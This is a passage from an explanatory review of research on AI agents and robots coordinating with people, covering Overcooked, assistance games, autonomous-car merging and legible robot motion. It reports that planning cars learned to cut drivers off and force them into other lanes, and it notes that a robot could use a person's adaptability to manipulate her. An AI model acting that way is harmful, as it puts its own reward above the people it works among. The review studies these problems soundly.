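| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In Forced Coordination, varied starting situations almost eliminated the problem, and in Counter Circuit they more than doubled the score with unfamiliar partners. Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar situations, rather than clashing conventions, cause most of the failures in Overcooked. This conclusion is less convincing for Coordination Ring, where 71 points of the original 118-point gap remained. The cooks there have to go round the loop in the same direction, which is a real convention.

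These scores come from agents playing with agents, so they can miss failures that appear when agents play with people. In Cramped Room, one of the two easiest kitchens, separately trained agents worked together almost perfectly. But when Gessler and colleagues played there with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had released, they could stop the agents from making progress just by leaving plates on several counters. Some agents stood in a corner, or repeatedly picked up an onion and put it down again. The agents they tried included some trained with a human model, so human data had not prevented this kind of failure either.

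*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment much like the one Carroll and colleagues had suggested six years earlier. The researchers trained a single agent by self-play across a large range of computer-generated kitchens. The agent never practised with a different partner, but it cooperated successfully with new partners, including people, in kitchens it had not seen before. An agent trained in many kitchens cannot rely on a habit such as always using the upper pot, because the next kitchen may not have one. Self-play therefore does not always produce a bad partner for people, and much depends on how narrow the training is.

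### Cross-Environment Co-Play

Zhang and colleagues combined varied kitchens with varied partners, which Jha and colleagues had tried without success. A simple foraging game shows why varying only the surroundings may not be enough. Two agents score only if they go to the same one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play with many goal positions coped well with new positions, but their scores fell with a new partner. When both the partner and the positions were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with varied partners and positions.

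Training has two stages, as in fictitious co-play. The researchers first train a set of partners by self-play, but across many computer-generated kitchens instead of one. The final pool contains six partners, each saved early, midway and late in training. A new agent then practises with this fixed pool, again in many kitchens.

During the second stage, the agent also learns to predict what will happen next. A recurrent network, which is a neural network with a memory, condenses what the agent has seen so far into a list of numbers, z. One part of the agent uses z to choose an action. Another part uses z and the chosen action to predict the next state of the kitchen, including where the partner will be. The prediction loss measures how wrong this is:

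loss = −log p(next state | z, the agent's own action)

The loss is 0.22 if the agent gave a probability of 0.8 to the state that followed, and 2.30 if it gave a probability of 0.1. Training maximises the expected score minus a constant times this loss. The agent knows its own action and can learn the rules of the kitchen, so most of the remaining uncertainty is about what the partner will do. Reducing the loss therefore pushes z to contain information about the partner.

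The researchers tested the agent with 73 people. Each person played one 200-step game with each of six types of agent, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The new agent had the highest average score in both kitchens, and people rated it more adaptive and less frustrating than the others. It had never seen either kitchen before, while four of the other types had trained specifically for the one they played in. None of the six had trained on human data, so we cannot tell from this study whether recordings of people would have improved the results further.

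When Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction part, the agent scored clearly lower with separately trained agents throughout training. They did not repeat this test with people. The test cannot show that the benefit came from predicting the partner, because the agent also learns how the kitchen works from the same loss.

Other measurements make it more likely that the partner matters. The agent predicted people's movements better than chance, although it had trained only with other agents. A probe could read from z whether an artificial partner came from early, midway or late in training, and did so more accurately as the game went on. When the researchers applied the same probe to games with people, the players it classed as most skilled reported the most experience with Overcooked, on average.

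The agent also acted on what it had learned about its partner. In one situation, the agent has an onion, the upper pot needs one more onion to start cooking, and the nearer pot on the right needs two. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually puts its onion in the nearer pot and leaves the partner to add the last one. With a less trained partner, it is more likely to go to the upper pot, which ensures that at least one soup starts cooking. But Zhang and colleagues note that z seems to capture a partner's general level of skill better than what that partner is about to do.

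### Putting human norms into words

Human data can also help in ways other than cloning a partner. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, studied a game in which one player controls a pedestrian and the other controls a vehicle that crosses the pedestrian's path. Each player starts with 50 points and loses some by changing speed. Whoever crosses first gains 50. If they collide, the pedestrian ends up with −150 points and the vehicle with −100.

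The researchers recorded 3,456 games between people and compared the successful ones with the rest. They found three patterns in good games:

- **Predictable outcomes.** It soon becomes clear who will go first. The researchers measured this with a neural network, trained on the recorded games, that estimates the probability of each outcome from the players' movements.
- **Complementary attitudes.** One player presses ahead and the other gives way. The researchers expressed each player's attitude as an angle, from 0° for complete selfishness to 90° for complete altruism. In good games the two angles add up to about 90°.
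- **Awareness of advantage.** The player who is closer or faster, or who has less to lose from a collision, usually goes first.

They wrote these patterns as explicit rules in a prompt for language models. Language models are too slow to play the game live, so the researchers trained four small neural networks to copy the decisions of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each under a different prompt. Twenty-four new participants then played with all four networks without knowing that their opponents were programs.

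With the norms prompt, the agent and the person together scored nearly four times as much as with a plain prompt that only described the game. The agent's own score rose about 2.5-fold. The combined score was 43% higher than in games between people.

The fourfold figure depends heavily on the choice of baseline. A collision loses the players so many points that a few can wipe out most of an average score. Suppose a pair scores 130 points in a game without a collision and −250 in a game with one. If a quarter of games end in a collision, the average is 35 points, and avoiding every collision would raise it 3.7-fold. The norms prompt's combined score was only 12% higher than that of a prompt telling the model to fear collisions more than it wanted to cross. That much simpler instruction would account for more than four-fifths of the gain over the plain prompt.

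At every step, the norms prompt also gave the model measures of both players' attitudes and of how uncertain the outcome was. The uncertainty measure came from the network trained on human games. The other prompts gave only positions, speeds and similar physical facts. Because the study tested the norms and these measures together, it cannot show that stating the norms alone would have been enough.

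Another prompt told the model to predict its opponent's next movement before choosing its own. The norms prompt's combined score was 51% higher, which implies that the prediction prompt still scored roughly 2.6 times as much as the plain one. The reason for this gain is unclear, since asking for a prediction barely changed the language models' choices when the researchers tested them on moments from recorded games.

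Yang and colleagues also trained networks to imitate the human players directly. In games between programs, these networks scored lower than the one based on the norms prompt. The network trained only on the best human games did worse than those trained on a wider range of games, probably because its training data included no recoveries from a bad start. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, with the norms built into its reward, did about as well as the network based on the norms prompt. Human data was therefore more useful in this game as a source of rules about good coordination than as a set of moves to copy.

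### How far do small games generalise?

In games like Overcooked, agents no longer seem to need recordings of people to learn to cooperate with them. Agents have become good partners for people by practising with enough different partners, in enough different kitchens, to be ready for most of what a person might do. Recognising what kind of partner they have still seems to help them, and the best evidence is what the Cross-Environment Co-Play agent learned about its partners and how it used that knowledge. A weaker argument for human models therefore still holds, which is that an agent benefits from being able to predict its partner but may not have to learn this from people.

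Overcooked makes that kind of preparation unusually easy because both players can see the whole kitchen and so rarely need to communicate. Gessler and colleagues designed new kitchens that hide some information, such as the current recipe, from one player. Practising from varied situations was no longer enough in these kitchens, and other-play, the method that worked fairly well with people in Hanabi, also did poorly in many of them. In the hardest kitchens, no fixed strategy can succeed because the partners must work out how to communicate during the game.

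The game also gives the agent an exact measure of success. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known, fixed reward, and that it may produce poor partners if people have other goals. The tomato soup example shows how quickly this can go wrong, even in a small kitchen. The problem is much harder for the calendar assistant. It could practise with thousands of simulated laboratory heads, but it would still have to find out whether the one it works for would rather meet a student or a funder.

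Larger tasks also allow far more possible partners. In Overcooked, fictitious co-play improved little when its pool grew beyond 32 agents, but Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large pool. In larger tasks, human data can show which partners an agent is likely to meet and which conventions they share. Small games such as Overcooked hardly test this use.

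## What changes when people react to the agent they are working with?

A forecast of what a person will do can stop being true once the agent acts on it. The person sees what the agent is doing and changes her plans, so the agent needs to predict how she would respond to each of its options.

Autonomous cars, for example, traditionally predicted the paths of other drivers and planned to stay out of their way, as Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues explain in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016). This approach treats other drivers as moving obstacles. If the car wants to join a busy lane and expects everyone there to hold their speed, it can only wait for a gap. Human drivers, by contrast, start to edge across, and somebody slows down to let them in.

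### Planning for the driver's response

Sadigh and colleagues gave the car a model of how the driver responds. For each action it is considering, the car works out what the driver would do, and then picks the action that turns out best for itself after her response. Sadigh and colleagues express this as one optimisation inside another:

driver's response to a = the action d that maximises R_driver(a, d)

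car's choice = the action a that maximises R_car(a, driver's response to a)

Here R_driver and R_car are the two rewards, which also depend on the current positions and speeds. The driver's reward is a weighted sum of features such as her distance from other cars and from the edge of the lane. The researchers learned the weights from people's driving in a simulator, assuming the drivers were noisily rational.

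The following merge uses invented numbers. The car can cut in close, merge ahead with a large gap, or wait and merge behind.

| Car's action | Driver's best response | Car's reward | Driver's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in close | Brake hard | 9 | 6 |
| Merge ahead with a large gap | Slow down a little | 7 | 9 |
| Wait and merge behind | Hold speed | 4 | 10 |

Suppose the car and the driver crash if the car merges ahead and she does not slow down, and that a crash is worth −100 to the car and −50 to her. A car that assumes she will hold her speed whatever it does predicts a crash from either way of merging ahead, so it waits and gets 4. A car that plans for her response predicts that she will brake rather than crash, so it cuts in close and gets 9.

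The plan depends on the driver noticing the car. If she fails to notice it with probability q, cutting in close is worth 9(1 − q) − 100q, which is more than 4 only when q is below about 4.6%. The car can reduce this uncertainty by making a small move and watching her reaction. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) found that a car that probed drivers this way learned about their driving style and attention significantly better than one that only watched.

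The method also simplifies the driver's reasoning. Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes the method as a leader–follower game, in which the car chooses first and the driver responds. A real driver might speed up to discourage the car from merging, but the modelled driver never tries to influence the car.

### When the car pushes people aside

If the car cuts in close instead of waiting, it gains 5 and the driver loses 4. Her loss doesn't affect the car's decision, because the car maximises only its own reward. In Sadigh and colleagues' work, the car learned to merge in front of people to slow them down, and to block two lanes so that they would move into a third. It also learned to back up slightly at a junction to encourage the other driver to go first. Nobody programmed these manoeuvres, and the same calculation produced all of them,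 whether pushy or polite.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, warned that cars that plan this way were starting to cut people off. Cars with cruder predictions had avoided this because they stayed out of everyone's way. Better human models therefore made it more important to give the car the right objective. The researchers subtracted a courtesy term from the car's objective, equal to the human driver's loss multiplied by a constant, λ. Her loss is how much less she gets than she would have got in some alternative situation. It cannot go below zero, so the car gets no bonus for making her better off than in the alternative.

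In the invented merge, the alternative is that she drives on undisturbed and gets 10. With λ = 1, the car's three options are worth 5, 6 and 4, so it merges ahead of her with a large gap. With λ = 4, the options are worth −7, 3 and 4, so it merges behind her.

Sun and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations on a one-tenth-scale road. When both vehicles started at 0.85 metres per second, a selfish car left a small gap and forced the human driver to brake. As a higher λ made the car more courteous, the gap grew until she could keep her speed. When both started at 0.9 metres per second, the courteous car slowed down and merged behind her.

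The result can depend on which alternative is used for comparison, and a model of the driver's behaviour cannot determine which comparison is fair. Suppose she wants to turn right in front of a courteous car coming from her left. If the alternative is a road without the car, or a car that does everything it can to help her, the courteous car slows down and lets her go. If the alternative is a car that keeps its speed, she would have had to wait anyway, so the courteous car can go first without counting as discourteous.

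In *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018), the car instead maximises a combination of both drivers' rewards. Sun and colleagues had considered including the other driver's whole cost, but thought it might make the car too cautious, because it would also count costs that the car did not cause. They also found that adding a courtesy term brought their model's predictions significantly closer to the paths that human drivers took in recorded traffic.

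### People who anticipate the agent

The driver in these models reacts to what the car is doing at that moment. Someone who uses an adaptive system for longer can also learn to anticipate what it will do, as the user does at the highest of the four levels of user model.

Çelikok and colleagues tested the idea with a version of Twenty Questions. A person thinks of a target word, and the system asks whether other words are relevant to it. She answers yes or no, trying to help the system find the target as quickly as possible. If the target is "harbour" and the system asks about "bread", she would simply say no. But if it asks about "train", she might say yes because she expects the system to move on to other kinds of transport and then to ships.

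The study compared two user models. The passive model treated each answer as a report of how relevant the word was. The active model assumed that the person was anticipating the next question and steering the system towards the target. Ten participants played with both systems, using 20 target words. They did better with the active model, and the difference was significant after 12 questions. The study was small, and participants were told to help the system, so it is unclear how often people steer a system without being asked.

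People can also adjust to what they think the agent is trying to do. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person and a robot who need both a hydrant and an extinguisher to put out a fire, where the person is closer to the hydrant. If the robot expects her to take the nearest tool no matter what the robot does, it will make a long trip to the extinguisher. If it takes into account that she is watching, it can head for the hydrant, and she will see this and fetch the extinguisher.

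Yu and colleagues built on level-k reasoning, an idea from economics. A level-0 player ignores what others are thinking, a level-1 player assumes that the others are at level 0, and so on. The standard version assumes that level-0 players act optimally. Yu and colleagues replaced this assumption with a model trained on people's recorded moves. In their version, a level-1 person expects the agent to move like an ordinary player and uses Bayes' rule to infer its goal from its moves.

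Three experiments used an 8-by-8 grid with two stars and two triangles. Each player could reach one star and one triangle, and the pair scored only if both ended up at the same kind of shape without colliding.

1. In the first experiment, 190 people played 30 games each, with instructions about which goal to reach. The model trained on their moves predicted 79% of the moves of people it had not seen before. Assuming that everyone took the shortest path predicted only 45%.
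2. In the second, 300 people watched short sequences of moves and guessed the player's goal. They were right only 55% to 60% of the time when the agent was not trying to make its goal clear. Training the agent to help a level-1 observer raised their accuracy, and it rose most when the observer's expectations came from the recorded moves.
3. In the third, 400 people played with one of five agents. The agent that had trained with a simulated level-1 partner scored significantly higher than each of the others, including one that had trained with a level-0 partner (p < 0.0001).

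The third experiment helps explain why human data gave mixed results in Overcooked. The agent trained with a level-0 model of people was not significantly better than one trained by fictitious co-play, which uses no human data. The clear improvement came from modelling how people respond to the agent.

Assuming that a person is thinking about the agent can also be a mistake. In simulations with a level-1 partner, the agent trained for that kind of partner scored 0.77, and the agent trained for a level-0 partner scored 0.66. With a level-0 partner, who ignored the agent's intentions, the first agent scored 0.58 and the second scored 0.63. The first agent's success with real participants therefore suggests that many of them tried to work out what it was doing, even though people in the second experiment found this difficult.

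### Agents and people that adapt to each other

Some people change their plans to suit a robot, and others insist on their own. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) describes robots that estimate how willing their partner is to adapt. In one task, a person and a robot carry a table through a door. The robot prefers to face the door so that it can see the exit. The person may want to turn the table the other way, and if they push in different directions, the table does not move.

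The robot represents the person's adaptability as the probability that she will switch to a strategy it has just demonstrated. To keep the calculation manageable, it assumes that she considers only the last few moves.

Suppose the robot treats her as equally likely to be a stubborn partner, who switches 10% of the time, or a flexible one, who switches 70% of the time. If it tries its preferred direction once and she refuses, the probability that she is stubborn rises to 75%. After a second refusal it is 90%, and the robot would do better to give in. If she had switched the first time, the probability that she is flexible would have been about 88%.

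Nikolaidis and colleagues also tested the method on a robot arm that people controlled with a joystick. The person wanted the arm to pick up one bottle first, while the robot had reason to prefer another. Three versions of the robot produced different results:

- A robot that always followed the person kept her trust but often reached the worse goal.
- A robot that always went for its own goal had the best possible performance, but people trusted it less.
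- A robot that estimated the person's adaptability performed better than the one that always followed, and people trusted it about as much.

This approach is useful only if the robot knows the better goal. An agent could use the same estimate of a person's adaptability to manipulate them.

People's willingness to adapt can also change from one task to another. In his doctoral thesis, Nikolaidis (2017) had people who had carried the table with the robot then meet it in a hallway, where one of them had to step aside. Of those who had insisted on their own way with the table, 79% did so again in the hallway. But only half of those who had adapted to the robot with the table adapted again, so a robot programmed to expect continued cooperation from them would often have been wrong.

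### When the person teaches the agent

If a person knows that an agent is learning from her, she can choose actions that teach it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as a game in which the person and the robot both receive the person's reward, but only she knows what it is. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward and updates these probabilities based on what she does. Researchers now call such games assistance games.

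Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a person's behaviour. The ordinary version assumes that the person acts as if nobody were learning from her. But making coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher explains the steps and shows where the spare coffee is.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a person who wants office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that the robot does not know. She first makes two items, in any combination, while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

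Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly more. If she thought only about her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. The robot would then conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 from the robot's.

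She can use the same reasoning to decide when to make one of each. Including the robot's share, two staples lead to a total of 92(1 − θ), two paperclips to 92θ, and one of each to 51. One of each is therefore best when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would choose this only if θ were exactly 0.5. The researchers conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach in this way, and so to break the assumption behind ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

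They also simulated a robot that learned where to go by watching a demonstration. An expert who ignored the robot went straight to the most valuable place and stayed there. A demonstrator who was teaching also visited another valuable place, and the robot estimated the reward more accurately. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, teaching worked significantly better on every measure. The robot learned best when it modelled the person's behaviour as somewhat random. If it assumed perfect behaviour, many different rewards predicted the same path, and if it assumed completely random behaviour, it could learn nothing from the path.

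### Making assistance games practical

Computing the best strategies for both players exactly is very hard. In general, when two cooperating players each have private information, the time needed can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Assistance games are easier because the only private information is the person's goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can replace the history of the game with its current probabilities for each goal.

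Even then, their method has to consider what the person would do under every possible goal. With four actions and ten goals, there are 4¹⁰ (more than a million) combinations at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the person knows her goal. But the robot still has to plan over all the beliefs it might come to hold, which is too slow for most practical uses.

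*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly and have to learn how to communicate. It gives efficient algorithms that let them approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reward. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which nobody has proved.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that helps someone build a house in a version of Minecraft without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. The assistant earns a point for each correct block and loses one for each wrong block. A standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, probably because most of its early guesses about the house were wrong and lost points.

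One part of AssistanceZero's neural network predicts which block belongs in each position, and another predicts what the person will do next. During training, the assistant uses both predictions to search through possible sequences of moves. With a simulated person, it built 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built only 3%, although it had very few recordings of a helper to learn from.

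Real participants also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

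Laidlaw and colleagues chose a model of the person before training the assistant, to make the problem manageable. The simulated person reacts to what the assistant builds, but she does not work out what the assistant has learned and plan how to teach it. The largest assistance game so far therefore leaves out much of the strategic teaching that the original theory described.

An assistant that uses language can ask a person what she wants, but questions take up her time. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that compares the expected value of acting now with the expected value of acting after an answer, minus a penalty for asking.

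In the example of the laboratory head's Friday morning, clearing it was worth 8 if she would write and 1 if she would not, while leaving her scattered free hours was worth 5 either way. If there is a 50% chance that she would write, the assistant's best choice without asking is to leave the scattered hours, worth 5. If it asks first, it can clear the morning only when she would use it, for an average of 6.5. It should ask as long as the interruption reduces the value to her by less than 1.5. If the chance is 95%, asking raises the average only from 7.65 to 7.85, so even a small interruption may not be worthwhile.

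Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant uses a language model to propose what the user might want and to simulate how the user would answer questions. On a test of household tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about one-fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, it often acted first and let them correct it. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions as they reasoned more. The users in these tests were language models, and real people may be less patient or give vaguer answers.

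### How many layers of reasoning are useful?

An agent may need only a few of the nested models that are possible in theory. Yu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people playing cooperative games reasoned at about level one or two. In the guessing game and the grid game, the gains with real people also came from adding a single layer, in which the person anticipates or interprets the agent.

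*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows what a further layer can add. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks, and have already stacked two. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, placed in either order. The person places the third block and the robot places the last.

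Suppose the robot starts with a 20% probability that she wants the low shape. She does want it, so she puts her block at the side. A robot that interprets her action literally assumes that someone who wanted the tall shape would also have put it there half the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the low shape rises only to one-third, so the robot puts its block on top and builds the wrong shape. Putting her own block on top would also have led to the tall shape, so she has no way to correct the robot, however rational it believes her to be.

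A robot with another layer of reasoning assumes she has thought about how a literal robot would respond. If she wanted the tall shape, she would put her block on top, because that would leave no doubt, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean the low shape. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough for the best possible result in games where each goal has its own distinguishing action and taking that action leaves the person no worse off. The proof assumes the person makes no mistakes, and they tested the method only in simulation.

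The extra layer can make the robot less accurate if people are not thinking about the robot. Suppose that 80% of people want the tall shape, and that these people place their block at the side or on top at random. The literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it is right 80% of the time. The robot with the extra layer misreads half of the people who want the tall shape, so it is right only 60% of the time. It does better than the literal robot only if more than half of those people deliberately signal what they want. But once people learn how it responds, they can all get the shape they want, including the 20% for whom the literal robot always builds the wrong one.

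## How can an agent act so that people can tell what it is doing?

In the block-building game, the person could use her move to show the robot which shape she wanted. An agent can reveal its own goals in the same way, by using its second-order model to choose actions that will lead an observer to the right conclusion.

Roboticists have worked this idea out in most detail for movement. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, start from two inferences that psychologists had already described:

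- **From action to goal.** Someone who sees a man pouring coffee beans into a grinder infers that he wants coffee.
- **From goal to action.** Someone who knows that he wants coffee expects him to pour beans into the grinder.

An agent's motion is legible if it lets an observer quickly and confidently infer the correct goal, and predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

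When more than one goal is possible, the movement people expect can differ from the one that best shows what the robot is trying to do. Suppose two bottles stand close together and a robot reaches for the one on the right. An observer who knows the goal expects the hand to go straight there. But an observer who doesn't know it can't tell at first which bottle the robot wants, because a straight reach looks much the same for either. She can tell sooner if the hand swings out to the right, although that is a less expected way to reach the bottle. Dragan and Srinivasa compare this to the neat handwriting people use when others have to read it, which nobody expects to find in a diary.

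### Calculating what an observer will infer

Both properties depend on a cost, C, which measures how inefficient a path looks to the observer. The simplest choice is the path's length. Predictability falls exponentially as the cost rises:

predictability = exp(−C(path))

Legibility is the probability that the observer assigns to the robot's true goal, averaged over the whole movement. Earlier moments count for more, for example in proportion to the time remaining. Calculating that probability is the difficult part and takes four steps.

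1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal G after seeing part of a path is proportional to P(path so far | G) × P(G).
2. The observer expects efficient paths but does not rule out others, so the probability of a whole path is proportional to exp(−C). This is noisy rationality with β = 1 and with cost as negative value.
3. P(path so far | G) is the share of the probability of all paths to G that belongs to paths with this beginning. It equals exp(−C(path so far)), times the sum of exp(−C) over all ways of finishing, divided by the sum of exp(−C) over all paths from the start to G.
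4. There are infinitely many paths, so Dragan and Srinivasa approximate each sum by a constant times exp(−V), where V is the cost of the cheapest path.

The result is:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(path so far) − V(here to G)) ÷ exp(−V(start to G))

For each goal G, the observer estimates how much more the robot's whole path to G will cost than going there directly. The observer then multiplies each goal's earlier probability by exp(−extra cost).

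Suppose a hand starts at (0, 0), the two possible goals are at (−1, 4) and (1, 4), and the observer initially thinks both are equally likely. The direct distance to either goal is 4.12. The table compares a straight reach to the right-hand goal with one that bends through (1.5, 2).

| | Straight reach, seen at (0.5, 2) | Bent reach, seen at (1.5, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance so far | 2.06 | 2.50 |
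| Shortest distance left to the right goal | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| Shortest distance left to the left goal | 2.50 | 3.20 |
| Extra distance if the goal is on the right | 0 | 0.44 |
| Extra distance if the goal is on the left | 0.44 | 1.58 |
| Weight of the right goal | 1 | 0.65 |
| Weight of the left goal | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| **Probability of the right goal** | **0.61** | **0.76** |

The bend raises the probability of the correct goal from 0.61 to 0.76, but it lengthens the whole path by 11%, from 4.12 to 4.56, and reduces the predictability score by about a third. We can approximate the legibility score by taking the probability of the correct goal after a quarter, half and three-quarters of the time, and weighting the three values 3, 2 and 1. The straight reach then scores 0.59 and the bent one 0.69.

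Dragan and Srinivasa's planner starts from the most predictable path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the legibility score. This exaggerates the robot's movements, as they often are in animation, although nobody programmed the planner to exaggerate. It exaggerates more when the goals are close together. If there are three goals in a row and the robot is heading for the middle one, it goes straight, because veering to either side would suggest a different goal. The planner may also steer closer to an obstacle than people expect if this makes the goal clearer.

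### Does legible motion help people?

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the two scores online with 432 people, using videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human arm. Some participants imagined how the hand would reach its goal, then watched a video and rated how well it matched what they had imagined. Others stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal.

Legible motion improved participants' guesses for all three characters. Their average score, which rewarded early correct guesses, was 6.75 for legible motion and 5.73 for predictable motion, where random guessing would score 2.5. The movements designed to be predictable matched expectations better for the dot, but not for HERB. The researchers report a better match for the human arm too, although the p-value they print (0.28) would not support this and may be a misprint. The effects were small, with the type of movement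 explaining only about 2% of the variation in either measure.

People who watch a video have nothing to do but guess. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 18 people prepare tea orders alongside a real robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the person had to work out which and fetch the matching ingredients. Each person worked with three kinds of motion, all of which took the same time:

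- **Functional motion** reached the cup without hitting anything, but could twist and turn on the way.
- **Predictable motion** went directly to the cup.
- **Legible motion** exaggerated the direction of the cup.

When two cups stood close together, people identified the correct cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = .01). When the cups were far apart, there was no difference. Twelve of the 18 people preferred legible motion.

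But the team did not finish the order significantly sooner (p = .27). Some people recognised the cup early but then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check. It is also hard to say how much predictable motion improves on functional motion in general. The difference was large in this study, but the researchers had deliberately chosen the least legible functional movements from a small set, and one participant thought the robot had tricked her.

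People also rated the legible motion as at least as predictable as the direct one, which contradicts the theory. Dragan and colleagues suspected that people were rationalising, and that whatever made the task easier came to seem natural. They showed 16 other people videos of both motions without a task, and about 70% said the direct one was closer to what they had expected. So asking people after a task whether an agent behaved as expected may mostly measure whether it was easy to work with.

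### When exaggeration becomes confusing

The formula for inferring goals is flawed because it never counts wasted effort against the robot. The cost of the path so far is the same whichever goal the robot has, so it cancels out when we compare goals. In the reaching example, a hand that swings out to (10, 2) travels nearly five times as far as it needs to. The formula still gives the correct goal a probability of 0.88, though a real observer would probably think the robot was broken.

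In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit the planner to a "trust region", so that it chooses the most legible path from those whose cost is below a fixed limit. They tested seven limits with 297 people, who watched a dot move slowly towards one of two goals and stopped the video when they felt sure which it was. People recognised the goal sooner as the limit rose to 40 on the study's cost scale. Higher limits brought no further improvement, but no significant decline either.

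The measure had not captured people's confusion. With the most exaggerated path, they either guessed almost immediately or waited until the end. The researchers then showed 90 people only the first half of a path and asked for a guess. People were more confident with the limit of 40 than with no exaggeration or a limit of 320. With the limit of 320, they were much more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal (p < .001).

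A trust region keeps the robot away from paths where the observer model fails, but does not correct the model. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a more general model in which the observer can also conclude that none of her explanations fits. The usual definition of legibility gives this conclusion zero probability. The next table adds "neither goal" to the reaching example with a small fixed weight, an invented 0.05 on the same scale as the weights in the previous table.

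| Hand passes through | Path length | Probability of the right goal, two goals only | Probability of the right goal, with "neither" possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2) | 4.12 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| (1.5, 2) | 4.56 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| (3, 2) | 6.43 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| (10, 2) | 19.42 | 0.88 | 0.00 |

A moderate bend in the robot's path is now best. A wide bend is no better than going straight, and a very wide one convinces the observer that neither object is the robot's goal.

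### What does the observer need to know?

The early studies assumed that an observer wants to know where the robot is going. That makes sense when two partners reach for objects on a table, but may not when they meet in a corridor. For *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk up and down a hallway two metres wide while a robot came the other way. They tested five versions of the robot. One signalled its destination, three signalled the side on which they would pass, and one signalled nothing. Two of the three that signalled a side adapted their choice to the person's movements.

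The researchers measured when, in each encounter, the person and robot had settled on paths that would keep them comfortably apart. This was 1.2 to 1.6 seconds before their closest point for the robots that signalled a side, 0.3 seconds before it for the one that signalled nothing and 0.1 seconds before it for the one that signalled its destination. The destination signal was useless because the hallway had only two ends and the robot was obviously heading for the one in front of it. People rated the two adaptive robots as more competent than the others. The robot that picked a side at random and kept to it scored no higher than the one that signalled nothing.

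It is less clear that people understood the robots better. When asked whether they could quickly tell where the robot was heading, they gave similar answers for all five robots. The robots that signalled a side also did more to avoid a collision. Moving aside early leaves more room even if the person hasn't noticed the signal, so part of the benefit may have come from the extra room rather than from communication.

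Another 45 people walked the hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. They still settled on a safe path earlier with the adaptive robots (1.8 and 2.4 seconds before they passed closest to the robot, compared with 0.8 seconds for the robot that signalled nothing). Their ratings of the robots did not differ significantly, so studies that rely only on questionnaires could miss this kind of benefit.

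A robot can also use its movements to show what it has inferred about a person. In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot while it infers her goal and helps her reach it. If she can't tell whether it has understood her goal, she may keep steering unnecessarily. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) tested a robot arm whose movements reveal which goal it has inferred. Users' average rating of how intuitive it was rose from 5.1 to 8.3, and their effort fell by 27%. The task took 12% longer, or about a second, so this kind of legibility is worthwhile only if the user's effort matters more than the delay.

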